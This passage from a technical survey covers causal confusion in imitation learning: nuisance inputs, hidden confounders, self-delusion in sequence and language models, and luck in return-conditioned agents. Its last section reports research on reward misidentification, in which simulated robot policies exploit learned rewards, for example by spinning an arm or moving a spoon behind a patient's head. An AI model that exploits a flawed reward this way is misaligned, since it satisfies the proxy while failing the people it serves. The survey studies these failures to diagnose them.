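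One standard way to look for causes using only the recordings is to test whether a state variable still carries information about the action once Z is known. De Haan and colleagues tried this on MountainCar, a simulated car that has to climb out of a valley, with the previous action added to the state as a nuisance variable. Without Z, the two true causes carried 0.377 and 0.707 bits of information about the expert's action, and the nuisance variable carried 0.654. Once Z was known, the figures fell to 0.013, 0.019 and 0.027, so the test found no causes.

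The faithfulness assumption fails here. The simulator computes the present state from the previous state and action, so X adds no information once Z is known. The previous action is part of Z, so its true figure must be zero. The 0.027 is estimation error, and it is larger than the figure for either true cause. De Haan and colleagues therefore use targeted interventions to repair their clones instead of analysing the recordings further.

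### Clones that could see the previous action

They tested whether cloning makes this mistake on MountainCar, the simulated one-legged robot Hopper, and the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. In each task they trained an expert by reinforcement learning, then cloned it twice from the same demonstrations with the same architecture. One clone also received the expert's previous action, as an extra number in the input or, in the Atari games, as a digit drawn on the screen. The other received random noise in place of the number or, in the Atari games, the unaltered image.

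Clones trained with and without the previous action as an input both reached nearly zero error on held-out demonstrations. The rewards of clones trained without it approached the expert's as the number of demonstrations grew, while clones trained with it needed many more demonstrations to do as well or never caught up. In Pong, the clone given the previous action had lower validation loss but earned less reward, so a developer choosing by validation loss would have picked the clone that played worse.

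An imitator that practises in the environment may avoid the problem. Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) adjusts a policy until the trajectories it produces resemble the expert's. Its training curves with and without the previous action as an input did not differ significantly, though on Hopper it needed about 1,500 episodes of practice.

De Haan and colleagues deliberately added the nuisance variable to these tasks. They cite a more natural case from *Monocular Plan View Networks for Autonomous Driving* (2019), in which Wang, Devin and colleagues trained networks to imitate the navigation system of the video game Grand Theft Auto V from 2.5 million frames. Each network received the view from the car and an overhead plan of the vehicles and pedestrians nearby. In some versions, the plan also showed the car's own recent positions. The game took control whenever the car stood still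 for 30 seconds, and each takeover counted as an intervention.

| Overhead plan | Recent positions shown | Perplexity on held-out data | Distance between interventions | Interventions per 100 m | Collisions per 100 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facing the direction of travel | No | 0.989 | 268.95 | 1.30 | 3.38 |
| Facing the direction of travel | Yes | 0.834 | 144.92 | 2.94 | 6.49 |
| North at the top | No | 0.969 | 235.85 | 1.70 | 2.46 |
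| North at the top | Yes | 0.853 | 96.70 | 2.56 | 6.60 |

The perplexity that Wang and colleagues report is a negative log-likelihood, so a lower figure means a better prediction of the expert's actions. With both kinds of plan, the history improved the predictions but made the driving much worse. De Haan and colleagues reproduce the figures for the direction-of-travel plan and call this result strong evidence that causal misidentification is common in realistic settings.

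The result is good evidence that a model with lower held-out error can drive worse, but weaker evidence about the mechanism, because the figures don't show which part of the input the network relied on. Wang and colleagues attribute the result to cloning's tendency to overfit the expert's data. Adding a road map instead of the history also shortened the distance between interventions, from 268.95 to 218.94, without improving the predictions, so some of the harm may come from adding extra input of any kind.

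### When the expert sees something the clone cannot

The network with the brake light has everything that the driver used and one input too many. A clone can also have too little. Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim (2020), in *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, put numbers on the driver who reacts to a tail light that the recordings leave out. Let Z now stand for the positions and speeds that a drone records from above, L for the tail light of the car in front, X for the driver's acceleration and Y for how well the drive goes. Each is 0 or 1, and U is a coin toss that nobody records. Then

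$$L = Z \oplus U, \qquad X = Z \oplus \neg L, \qquad Y = X \oplus Z \oplus L,$$

where ⊕ gives 1 if its two inputs differ and 0 if they match, and ¬ swaps 0 and 1.

Substituting the driver's rule for X into the equation for Y gives 1 every time, so the driver is perfect. A clone that sees only Z has no information about L, because the coin toss makes both values equally likely. In the recordings, the driver accelerates half the time whatever Z is. The clone copies this exactly and scores 0.5. Neither more data nor a cleverer rule would help, since every rule based on Z alone scores 0.5.

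Cloning can succeed even when an input is missing. Zhang and colleagues give a condition that is necessary and sufficient when only the graph is known. The clone can match the expert's results if and only if conditioning on some set of its inputs makes the action and the outcome independent in the graph once the arrows leaving the action are removed. It does this by copying the probabilities of the expert's actions given those inputs. The condition is a version of the back-door criterion, applied to an unmeasured outcome.

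If we remove the arrow from the tail light to the outcome in the highway example, positions and speeds satisfy the condition. The driver still reacts to the light, perhaps out of habit, but the light affects the outcome only through that reaction. A clone that copies the driver's distribution of accelerations given positions and speeds will often act differently from the driver on a particular occasion. Over many drives, though, each combination of traffic and acceleration occurs as often as it did in the recordings, and nothing else connects the driver's choice with the outcome, so the distribution of outcomes is the same.

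The condition can also rule out an input. In an experiment based on highway traffic recordings, Zhang and colleagues let the clone see whether a car on the left was braking. That depended on the tail light and the weather, and the weather also affected the outcome. The expert's speed did not depend on the weather, but a clone that predicts speed partly from the left-hand car makes its own speed vary with the weather. The gap between the clone's distribution of outcomes and the expert's was 0.2937 with this input and 0.0018 without it. Again, more information made the clone worse, and here unlimited recordings would not have corrected this.

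If the missing fact stays the same for a whole episode, the clone may be able to infer it. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022), in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, tested this with a simulated robot whose expert knew how fast it was supposed to run. The learner saw only whether it was currently above or below that speed. Giving the clones a memory of the last five steps made them worse, although it should have helped, and they tended to repeat their own past actions. Policies trained with DAgger, a method in which the expert corrects the learner during its own runs, did not get worse with memory. Swamy and colleagues attribute the repetition to the clone treating its own actions as though the expert had chosen them, an error that others call self-delusion.

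Some noise is hidden from the expert as well as the clone. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska, 2025) addresses both this noise and facts that only the expert sees. Its method uses each trajectory's history as an instrument, a variable that is related to the clone's inputs but independent of the noise. The method imitated experts better than earlier causal methods in simulated control tasks, but it depends on the history being independent of the noise.

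### Is it only covariate shift?

In *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) accept that clones with access to past actions fail, but they reject causal confusion as the explanation. They blame covariate shift, a change in a model's inputs between training and use, and argue that feedback drives it. When a clone makes a small error, its next input is one that the expert seldom produced, so another error becomes more likely. A clone that has learned to repeat its previous action is a severe case, because braking once by mistake can make it keep braking.

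Suppose the clone errs with probability ε on the states the expert visits, and a run lasts T steps. If errors didn't compound, the expected number of mistakes would be Tε. Because they can compound, the worst-case bound for cloning is T²ε. With ε at 0.001 and T at 1,000, Tε is one mistake and T²ε is 1,000, or one at every step.

Spencer and colleagues distinguish three regimes. In the easy regime, the model is flexible enough to represent the expert exactly, and enough data will reduce ε to zero. In the hard regime, the model can't represent the expert exactly, and the expert never visits some of the states the clone will reach, so the data contain no examples of how to recover from them. Only further help from the expert can then stop the errors from compounding.

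They call the remaining regime "Goldilocks" and suspect that it is common in practice. Here too the model cannot represent the expert exactly, but the expert visits every state at least occasionally, so the clone visits no state more than C times as often as the expert does. Cloning's error is then at most proportional to TCε. With a simulator, a developer can see which states the clone reaches and give the matching demonstrations more weight. This removes the factor C if the weights are accurate.

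Spencer and colleagues point out that de Haan's confounder, the previous state and action, is fully observed. If the clone's inputs include everything the expert responds to, $P(A \mid \mathrm{do}(X))$ equals $P(A \mid X)$, the distribution that cloning estimates. A flexible enough model with unlimited data on every kind of state will therefore learn the right policy. They also repeated de Haan's cloning experiments with stronger optimisation and different types of model, and report reasonable results. They concede that a hidden confounder would cause failure even with unlimited data.

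The mathematical point is correct. Once the pedestrian is among the inputs, the light adds nothing to a perfect prediction of the driver's action. But the equality is useful only for states that occur in the data. If a close pedestrian appears with the light still off for only one frame per stop, the estimate for that state rests on very few frames, and if that state never occurs, the data provide no estimate. The intervention concerns precisely those states, so the overlap condition applies here too, and it resolves much of the dispute. De Haan and colleagues identify the input that the clone wrongly relied on, while Spencer and colleagues explain why the data left that possible and why it did so much harm on the road.

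The two explanations still predict different results in some tests. One could alter only the dashboard light in held-out frames. The clone isn't driving, so no feedback can occur, and if its action changes, it has learned the wrong cause. If it ignores the light in this test but still drifts off the road when driving, its only problem is compounding errors. One could also add recordings in which the light doesn't match the presence of a pedestrian, and check whether the clone then performs as well as one trained without the light as an input. Spencer and colleagues predict that it will, provided the model is flexible enough. If the clone still performs worse than the expert after that, its inputs probably lack something the expert responded to.

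De Haan's results suggest that the problem is a shortage of data, since some of the clones that saw the previous action caught up when they had more demonstrations. Swamy and colleagues, two of whom also co-wrote *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, also class de Haan's problem as covariate shift and separate it from missing information. *On Covariate Shift of Latent Confounders in Imitation and Reinforcement Learning* (2021) makes the same distinction but keeps the causal vocabulary. It uses "causal confusion" for cases where the learner can see the nuisance variables but doesn't know the causal structure, and treats hidden confounders as a separate problem.

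### Robot policies trained on large datasets

Larger datasets do not necessarily prevent causal confusion. Open X-Embodiment, a collection that many laboratories use to train general-purpose robot policies, holds over a million recorded episodes. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) told three policies trained on this collection to put a spoon on a towel in a simulator. All three consistently went to pick up a Coke can, a task from a different part of the collection.

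Xing and colleagues then reproduced the error on a real robot arm with π0, a strong vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. They fine-tuned it on two tasks, each filmed from a different camera position. When they gave π0 the camera view from one task and the instruction from the other, it carried out the task that matched the camera position.

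In this case, the arm doesn't move the camera, so the robot's errors cannot feed back into the viewpoint. Causal confusion can therefore arise without feedback. The case closely fits Spencer and colleagues' wider claim that such failures come from gaps in the data.

A formula in the same paper shows why a dataset can be huge and still have such gaps. Take an equal mixture of two datasets that have no tasks and no viewpoints in common, and suppose that task and viewpoint are independent within each one. The normalised mutual information between task and viewpoint, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if each determines the other, is then

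$$\frac{4}{C + 4},$$

where C is the total entropy, in bits, of the tasks and viewpoints inside the two datasets. With a single task and a single viewpoint in each, C is 0 and the result is 1. With eight equally common tasks and eight equally common viewpoints in each, C is 12 and the result falls to 0.25. Recording more episodes of the same kind leaves C unchanged.

π0 did much better after Xing and colleagues added demonstrations with a third object, filmed from both camera positions. They used a score that was higher when the robot more often did the task that went with the camera. This score dropped from 0.6 to 0, and the success rate on the mismatched combinations rose from 0.2 to 0.75. Generating artificial images of each task from the other camera's position gave a score of 0.15 and a success rate of 0.55.

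In a simulated test with a smaller model, raising the number of viewpoints from 2 to 10 but giving every task its own viewpoint reduced success on new combinations to zero. The irrelevant features therefore need to vary independently of the task. This is a problem for large collections, because each laboratory tends to record its own tasks in its own room.

Rebalancing the existing demonstrations can also work if someone finds the right ones. In *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), a robot has to pull a book from a shelf horizontally or vertically, depending on whether another book lies on top of it. In the demonstrations, each motion mostly appeared with one background colour. A method called Cupid traced the policy's failures to demonstrations of horizontal pulling against a white background, and after rebalancing, the policy succeeded 84 percent of the time.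 A competing method, which trains classifiers to tell failed states from successful ones, wrongly attributed the failures to the stacked book, which was only correlated with them.

Work from the second half of 2026 still treats the problem as open. *CofactVLA* (2026) models familiar objects and layouts as a confounder that can override the written instruction. Its remedy includes a second branch that doesn't receive the instruction, which is used to estimate what the robot would have done from the image alone. *What Matters, When?* (September 2026) describes visual robustness as unresolved even in pretrained vision-language-action policies.

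Imitation policies also still have difficulty using history, but newer ones fail differently. Torne, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction*, compared how well a robot's previous action predicts its next one with how well an expert's does. Older policies that predict one action by regression were more predictable than the expert, as they would be if they copied their previous action. Diffusion policies, a newer type that generates actions by gradually removing noise, were far less predictable than the expert but still got worse when given a longer history, so copying cannot fully explain the difficulty.

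In *BPP*, Sobol Mark, Liang and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause using tasks that require memory. In one, a simulated robot enters a seven-digit password on buttons that change places between episodes, so it has to keep track of how many it has pressed. Diffusion policies that planned 50 steps at a time handled history much better than those that planned 10, but they still fell well short of a policy that was given the task's true state.

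Sobol Mark and colleagues then trained the policy's image encoder to predict the number of buttons pressed, which was the information the policy needed. The predictions improved on expert demonstrations, but their accuracy on the policy's own runs fell from 86 to 18 percent, and the policy's success rate fell from 56 to 19 percent. The encoder had apparently learned to infer this number from cues that hold only when an expert is in control. They conclude that the bottleneck is the coverage of possible histories, much as Spencer and colleagues would have predicted, and that changing the training objective doesn't remove it.

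One solution is to show the policy only a few key moments, such as each press of a button, instead of the full history. A vision-language model picks out these moments. Many different histories then look alike to the policy, so the demonstrations cover far more of what it will encounter. In four real-world tasks, this gave success rates 70 percent higher than the best alternative. However, a person must specify which events count as key moments for each task, so the designer supplies part of the causal knowledge that the demonstrations lack.

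## When a model treats its own actions as evidence

An imitator can have the right inputs and predict the expert as well as possible, yet still go wrong when it starts to act. In a recording, an action is evidence about what the expert knew. A model that has only learned to continue recordings will treat its own actions as the same kind of evidence, even though they carry no such information. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) call this error self-delusion in *Shaking the foundations*.

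### The prize and the frog

The paper's smallest example has two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. Let θ be the box with the prize, a the box someone opens, and o what they find. The prize is equally likely to be in box 1 or box 2. An expert who knows θ always opens the box with the prize, so in recordings of the expert, P(o = prize | a) = 1 for both boxes.

A model learns from these recordings, which leave out θ, and then has to choose a box. The expert opened each box half the time, so the model picks one at random, say box 1. If it conditions on this choice as it would on the expert's, the only arrangement that fits has the prize in box 1, so it assigns probability 1 to finding the prize. It would do the same if it picked box 2. The correct value is P(prize | do(a = 1)) = 1/2, because a random pick doesn't depend on where the prize is.

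The two ways of updating look like this side by side:

$$P(\theta \mid a, o) \propto P(o \mid a, \theta)\;P(a \mid \theta)\;P(\theta) \qquad\qquad P(\theta \mid \mathrm{do}(a), o) \propto P(o \mid a, \theta)\;P(\theta)$$

The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so dividing by the total over both boxes gives the probabilities. The formula on the right omits P(a | θ), the probability that the expert would choose a if the prize were in box θ. The term is needed when the expert chose, because θ influenced the choice. The model chose without knowing θ, so its choice was equally probable whichever box held the prize, and the term cancels. Before the box is open, neither formula includes o, and the left-hand formula gives θ = 1 a probability of 1 while the right-hand one leaves it at 1/2.

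The causal graph determines which formula is right. If somebody put the prize into the box the expert had chosen, the recordings would look the same, and a model that expected a prize in whichever box it chose would be correct.

In a single round the delusion does no harm, since the model cannot do better than guess. It becomes harmful when the model still has something to decide. For example, a model that is already certain of the prize would not pay to look inside the box first.

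### Longer sequences

Ortega and colleagues also use a five-armed bandit, a gambling machine with five levers. One arm pays out with probability 0.75 and the others with 0.25. The expert knows which arm is best and pulls it 60 percent of the time, and each of the others 10 percent of the time. When the expert pulls arm 3, the odds that arm 3 is best rather than any other given arm are multiplied by six. If the pull pays nothing, those odds are cut to a third. So a model that counts its own pulls as the expert's will double the odds on arm 3 every time it pulls that arm and gets nothing.

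| What has happened | Probability that arm 3 is best, conditioning on own pulls | Same probability, treating own pulls as interventions |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 20% | 20% |
| One pull of arm 3, which pays | 82% | 43% |
| One pull of arm 3, which pays nothing | 33% | 8% |
| Five pulls of arm 3, none of which pays | 89% | 0.1% |

In two of three twenty-round runs, the imitator that conditioned on its own actions settled on a wrong arm. The imitator that treated its actions as interventions was mostly pulling the best arm by the end of all three. It draws a value of θ from its current beliefs, then acts as the expert would if that value were true. This rule is the same as Thompson sampling, a standard method for balancing exploration and reward.

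Swamy and colleagues call the repetition latching. When they varied the noise in the expert's choices and in the feedback, they found that a slight change could decide whether the imitator eventually matched the expert or stayed stuck. A short calculation for the bandit above suggests why. Let ε be the chance that a payout misleads, either because a bad arm pays or because the best arm doesn't. An imitator that is almost sure of a wrong arm pulls it 60 percent of the time and the best arm 10 percent. In an average round, its own actions add 0.5 ln 6 to the log odds favouring the wrong arm over the best one, while the payouts subtract

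$$0.7\,(1 - 2\varepsilon)\,\ln\frac{1 - \varepsilon}{\varepsilon}.$$

The two are equal when ε is 1/7. When ε is smaller, payouts are less noisy and the evidence eventually corrects the imitator. In this bandit ε is 1/4, so payouts are noisy enough that the imitator can stay stuck permanently.

### When the error disappears

If the model can see θ, conditioning and intervening give the same predictions, because the action adds no information about θ. The same is true if no hidden variable influenced the expert. In cases between these and the frog example, the damage depends on where the evidence about θ comes from. *Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference* (Vuorio, de Haan and colleagues, 2022) describes drivers who have heard the weather forecast and slow down for ice that nobody can see. A car that imitates them without the forecast could conclude from its own high speed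 that there is no ice. It will drop that conclusion if the road gives clear signs of ice early on. Vuorio and colleagues expect the worst delusions when the expert acts predictably and the environment responds noisily, so that most of the apparent evidence comes from the actions.

Self-delusion is easy to mistake for the causal confusion of the brake-light case because both can make a clone repeat itself. In causal confusion, the learner relies on the wrong input even though the right one is available, and sufficiently varied recordings would correct it. In self-delusion, the learner predicts the expert correctly. Past actions really are informative in the recordings, and more recordings only confirm that they are. The learner goes wrong when it updates on its own actions as if they were the expert's. One way to tell the two problems apart would be to give the clone whatever the expert knew,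 which removes self-delusion but could leave a clone still relying on the brake light.

### Training on the model's own actions

Ortega and colleagues' remedy uses two training signals. Factual teaching applies to observations: the model predicts what will happen next, and the penalty depends on what does happen. Counterfactual teaching applies to actions. The model predicts the expert's next action and samples its own action from that prediction. The sampled action goes into the history, and the environment responds to it. The expert, who knows θ, reveals what it would have done at that point. The penalty is $-\log P(\bar a)$, where $\bar a$ is the expert's action, which the training procedure then discards.

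It works because the model chose every action in the history without knowing θ. Those actions carry no information about θ, so the best predictor of the expert learns to ignore them as evidence and use only their effects. The procedure is close to DAgger, which was designed to reduce compounding errors, a problem that shrinks as the clone's predictions improve. When θ is hidden, the expert's corrections remain necessary however good the predictions are.

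Recordings alone are generally not enough. If the model samples an action that differs from the recorded one, the recording doesn't show what would have happened next, and another recording that starts with the model's action may come from an episode with a different θ. Adding more recordings doesn't fix this. *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (2022) gives an algorithm for determining from a causal diagram whether imitation over several steps is possible when the expert and imitator see different things.

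Vuorio and colleagues found an exception, but its conditions are demanding. If θ stays fixed within an episode, episodes are infinitely long, and every combination of state and action keeps recurring, each recording contains enough data to estimate both how its environment behaves and how its expert acts. The imitator can then compare only its environment's behaviour with that in each recording, and follow the experts whose environments match. The researchers' practical method relaxes these conditions by letting the imitator explore.

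*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) tests retraining without an expert. In its game, a player flips 15 switches to match a secret code and open a padlock. The first ten digits never change, but the last five vary between games, and only the experts in the recorded games know them. A model trained on these recordings learns that the padlock opens once somebody has set the last switches, so it expects its own guesses to work. Further training on its own attempts, with the failures labelled as failures, cut the Kullback–Leibler divergence between its predictions and the true chance of success from 1.39 to 0.18. The share of games it solved barely moved, from 16.3 to 17.1 percent, because the model had learned that its choices were only guesses but still had no information about the last five digits.

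### Asking for success

Some agents let the user specify a desired outcome. A Decision Transformer learns from recordings to predict the next action, given the situation and the return, meaning the total reward that the episode went on to earn. The user then enters a high return, and the model produces actions that tended to accompany such returns. Ortega and colleagues point out that choosing the goal is itself an action. A high return in a recording is evidence that conditions were favourable, but the model wrongly treats a high return entered by the user as the same kind of evidence.

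Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, show the cost with a choice of three actions that the recordings contain equally often. One always earns 1. Another is a gamble that earns 1 half the time but loses 2.5 on average, and the third is a gamble that never earns exactly 1. Of the episodes that earned 1, two thirds took the safe action and one third gambled. A model asked for a return of 1 copies these proportions and earns

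$$\tfrac{2}{3} \times 1 + \tfrac{1}{3} \times (-2.5) \approx -0.17$$

on average, when the safe action would have earned 1 every time. Unlimited data would not change this, because filtering by return leaves out the gambles that lost.

Paster and colleagues prove that, given enough data, such a model reliably reaches its target if and only if knowing the target does not improve predictions of how the environment will respond. Their alternative groups episodes in a way that carries no information about luck, and conditions on each group's average return. In the gambling task, it earned the full 1.0, while the ordinary method earned −0.02. On the puzzle game 2048, it scored 0.81 and the ordinary method scored 0.57.

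A related failure can occur without luck or hidden facts in the environment. Douglas and colleagues describe a game in which a player chooses a diamond or a heart three times. Three diamonds always win, opening with a heart wins half the time, and anything else loses. If the recorded players chose at random, two thirds of the winners opened with a heart, because few players who opened with a diamond chose two more. A model asked to win therefore opens with a heart two thirds of the time. The model would have followed an opening diamond with two more, but its first choice is based on how the recorded players would have continued.

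Here retraining does improve play. The model wins 2/3 of its games at first, then 3/4, 5/6 and 9/10 as it learns repeatedly from its own wins. Douglas and colleagues prove that this process converges on an optimal policy in finite problems where an episode either succeeds or fails, if the starting policy gives every action some chance of being chosen.

### Evidence from language models

In a conversation, a language model's own words are its actions and the user's words are its observations. Douglas and colleagues imagine a model that doesn't know who wrote a research paper and guesses "Maxwell". People who name an author in writing have usually checked, so the model then treats its own guess as evidence that Maxwell is the author. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) instead attributes false statements to training and grading that reward guessing over admitting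 uncertainty. The two accounts are compatible, since a reward for guessing could explain the first "Maxwell" and self-delusion could explain the later ones.

Experiments confirm that a model's earlier output influences what it does next. In *Written Once, Read Differently*, Armstrong (2026) put a yes or a no into the model's own turn, for example in reply to "Is chess a sport?", and measured the effect on its answer to a different question about chess. He tested 22 open-weight models on 3,600 pairs of questions. The first answer was an intervention because the experimenter chose it, and it reflected nothing the model knew. It still shifted the second answer, and removing a single direction from the model's internal activity eliminated at least 83 percent of the effect in every model.

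Whether this is a delusion depends on the task. In Armstrong's main prompt, the model had to answer as a randomly selected adult in a survey. Someone who considers chess a sport may well hold related opinions, so the model's first answer is legitimate evidence about the character it is playing. An assistant asked for facts does not have this reason to treat its own answer as evidence. Instruction tuning also changed the effect but did not simply remove it. Pushing along the same internal direction moved the second answer the opposite way for up to 21 percent of questions in the base models, and for 14 to 49 percent in the instruction-tuned versions.

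Other evidence fits the theory less well. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025) found that a language model changed its mind less often when it could see its own earlier answer. When the researchers attributed the visible answer to another model, the effect disappeared, and the model changed its mind 33.2 percent of the time when the answer was visible and 31.3 percent when it was hidden. A model that treated all text as the work of an informed writer should have moved towards the answer in both cases. Ignoring another model's answer while sticking to one's own is also roughly the opposite of good updating, because the other model's answer is more likely to contain new information.

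Agents that reason before acting are also sensitive to their own text. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) tested this by adding one sentence to an agent's reasoning, asserting that its second-choice action was correct. This raised the agent's preference for that action, mainly because of what the sentence said rather than the added length. The effect weakened as the reasoning went on.

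### What a passive learner can know about acting

Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) show in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* that a system trained only on recordings can learn to act on causes, despite the risk of self-delusion, if it can experiment during use. It needs a strategy of intervening on each variable to find the causal structure, and then using that structure to reach the goal.

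They cloned an expert that did this with five variables, A to E, whose causal graph changed in every episode. The expert set each variable in turn, watched the results, and then chose the intervention that would raise a specified variable the most. In the training episodes, D never affected E, directly or indirectly. In the test episodes, D was the strongest influence on E or lay on the path from the strongest influence to E. The clone still earned close to the maximum reward. Its choices were closer to the expert's than to those of any of four simpler rules, such as repeating whichever intervention had produced the highest value or following correlations.

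The result is consistent with Ortega and colleagues, because this expert began each episode knowing no more about the graph than the clone did. The hidden structure did not affect the expert's choice of experiments except through results that the clone could also see. The term P(a | θ) therefore makes no difference once the history is known. By contrast, the stock trader described by Douglas and colleagues has private information and profits from every trade, so a model that learns from those trades will expect a profit whatever it buys. It therefore matters whether the people in the recordings were finding something out or already knew it.

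Lampinen and colleagues argue against Pearl's claim that learning from data alone confines a system to associations. They point out that data from an experiment are still interventional when someone only reads about them in a paper. Text from the internet contains many interventions, often with explanations. They tested Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters trained only to predict the next word, on a task in which it had to find out by experiment whether colour, shape or texture earned a reward. Given four worked examples covering two of the features, Chinchilla could extend the strategy to the third, but only when the examples included explanations or reasoning.

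These were small problems, with few variables and a limited choice of experiments. Lampinen and colleagues don't claim that passive learning is as good as active learning, and they expect models that also train on their own actions to develop more robust strategies.

### What a robust agent must have learned

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, prove that any agent that chooses optimally under a large enough set of distribution shifts must have learned the causal model of its environment, however it was trained. They do this by reconstructing the model from the agent's choices alone.

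A bet shows how this is possible. Suppose an agent bets on whether a patient has a fever, and is told that with probability q somebody will infect the patient, and otherwise will induce a fever directly. If it switches from betting on a fever to betting against one when q passes 5/8, the two outcomes must be equally likely there:

$$\tfrac{5}{8}\,P(\text{fever} \mid \mathrm{do}(\text{infection})) + \tfrac{3}{8} = \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

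Infection therefore causes a fever with probability 0.2. With enough switching points like this, we can work out every causal arrow and probability among the variables that affect the agent's utility, including variables the agent never observes.

The theorem requires the agent to handle interventions on all of those variables, including mixtures of interventions, but allows it to know which shift has occurred. It also requires that the best decision depend on the state of the environment, and it does not hold for some finely balanced environments. If the agent is slightly worse than optimal, the recovered model is approximate, and its error grows in proportion to the agent's shortfall. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an approximately correct causal model is enough to find good policies under such shifts.

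Richens and Everitt's most restrictive assumption is that the agent's decision doesn't affect the environment variables that determine its utility. This holds for a forecaster but not for a tutor or a driver. They expected their result to extend to cases where the assumption fails, and *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) cites a later paper that extends it.

The theorem doesn't guarantee that training produces a causal model. If two causal graphs fit the training data equally well, no learner trained passively on those data can determine which one is right, so the theorem implies that none can be guaranteed to cope with every shift.

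Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, replace new environments with new goals. They consider agents that can pursue sequences of up to n subgoals and succeed at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent. From the choices of such an agent they recover the probability P that an action in one state leads to another, with an error of at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

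The method has the agent choose between two bets, for instance that an action will succeed at most k times in n attempts or that it will succeed more than k times. For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the bound is about 0.11 with 51 subgoals and 0.03 with 501. An agent that optimizes only for the immediate result needs no such model, and its choices reveal nothing.

An agent needs less causal knowledge to handle new goals than to handle new environments. It can know exactly how its actions change two variables from one moment to the next without knowing whether one variable causes the other within the same moment. It needs to know this only if somebody intervenes on one of the variables.

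Both theorems assume deterministic policies and a bound on the agent's worst performance, and the 2025 result also assumes that the agent sees the whole state of its environment. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) allows random choices and requires good performance only on average. Even under these weaker assumptions, an agent that can't see part of the state must keep a memory that distinguishes histories with different futures, at least where its tasks test the difference. One can recover the effects of actions from an agent that sees the whole state, but even a perfect agent's choices don't generally determine what would have happened if it had acted otherwise. Nayebi also has to assume that the probabilities after an action are close to those after do(action), and recordings of an informed expert can violate this assumption.

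Current systems often lack the robustness that these theorems assume. In *stable-worldmodel* (2026), even modest shifts made planning with learned world models substantially worse. On a task of pushing an object into place, the prediction errors for successful and failed plans largely overlapped, so a low error did not reliably indicate that a plan would work.

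## Learned rewards that pass their tests and fail when optimised

A learned reward, like a learned world model, can be accurate on the recordings and wrong in the situations an agent reaches by acting. Tien, He and colleagues (2022) call this reward misidentification in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*. The reward predicts held-out comparisons well, but a policy that optimises it behaves poorly. They studied this in simulated robot tasks whose true reward is a known formula, so they could measure exactly how poorly the policies performed.

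### Three simulated robots

In the first task, Reacher, a two-jointed arm has to bring its fingertip to a target. In Feeding, a robot carries food on a spoon to a patient's mouth, and in Itch Scratching it scratches a spot on a patient's arm. Tien and colleagues trained an expert on the true reward for each task. They then made the expert act at random for some fraction of its steps, from none to all, and recorded 324 runs. They compared every pair of runs, 52,326 in all, and labelled the one with the higher true reward as better. Because the labels were computed from the true reward, they contained no human error or bias.

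A small neural network learned a reward from these comparisons using the Bradley–Terry model. Tien and colleagues tested it on 1,770 pairs from 60 other runs. They then trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true reward, for a million steps each, and scored both policies with the learned reward.

| | Reacher | Feeding | Itch Scratching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned reward's accuracy on held-out pairs | 0.966 | 0.976 | 0.928 |
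| Success rate of the policy trained on the learned reward | 0.100 | 0.603 | 0.013 |
| Success rate of the policy trained on the true reward | 0.827 | 0.990 | 0.970 |
| Learned reward's score for the first policy | 45.0 | 277.2 | 16.6 |
| Learned reward's score for the second policy | 3.4 | 124.0 | 10.3 |

A policy can perform badly because its reward is wrong, or because reinforcement learning failed to find behaviour that scores well under that reward. The last two rows rule out the second explanation. In all three tasks, the bad policy scored higher under the learned reward than the competent policy did. If the search had failed, the competent policy should have scored higher.

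A fourth robot, the running HalfCheetah, is an example of a training failure. The reward learned from the largest dataset gave 191 points to the policy trained on it and 816 to the policy trained on the true reward. Because the learned reward ranked the better runner higher, Tien and colleagues blame the reinforcement learning for that result.

### A spinning arm and a spoon behind the head

The Reacher policy folds its arm and spins very fast. The learned reward correctly ranks a run in which the arm only folds below one that reaches the target, but it scores folding and spinning far above both. In the recordings, high angular velocity was weakly correlated with high reward, so the network gave it a small positive weight. This barely reduced the accuracy of the ranking on recorded runs. But the optimised policy controls its own speed and spins much faster than the arm ever did in the recordings,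 so even a small weight produces a high score.

The Feeding policy moves the spoon past the mouth and behind the patient's head. Let d be the spoon's position relative to the mouth along one axis, negative in front of the face and positive behind it. The part of the true reward that concerns distance behaves like −|d|, which is highest at the mouth. Nearly all the recorded runs approach from the front, where d is negative and

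$$-|d| = d.$$

A network that learns "reward increases with d" is therefore correct for almost every recorded state. Beyond the mouth, the true reward falls while the learned reward keeps rising.

The scratching robot makes both kinds of mistake. It turns the last section of its arm in a circle because the network rewards the movement of two joints, and the robot also minimises a signed distance.

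### How much of this is causal confusion?

The spinning arm fits the definition because the learned reward depends on angular velocity, which is a nuisance variable. Reacher's true reward depends only on the fingertip's distance from the target and the force applied at the joints. Intervening on the velocity while holding those fixed would change the learned reward but not the true one. This is the same error as the driver's clone relying on the brake light.

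The spoon's position, by contrast, is a cause of the true reward. A network given a perfect causal graph of the feeding task could still learn the wrong reward function, because an arrow from position to reward doesn't specify the reward when the spoon is behind the head. This is a failure of extrapolation, or extremal Goodhart.

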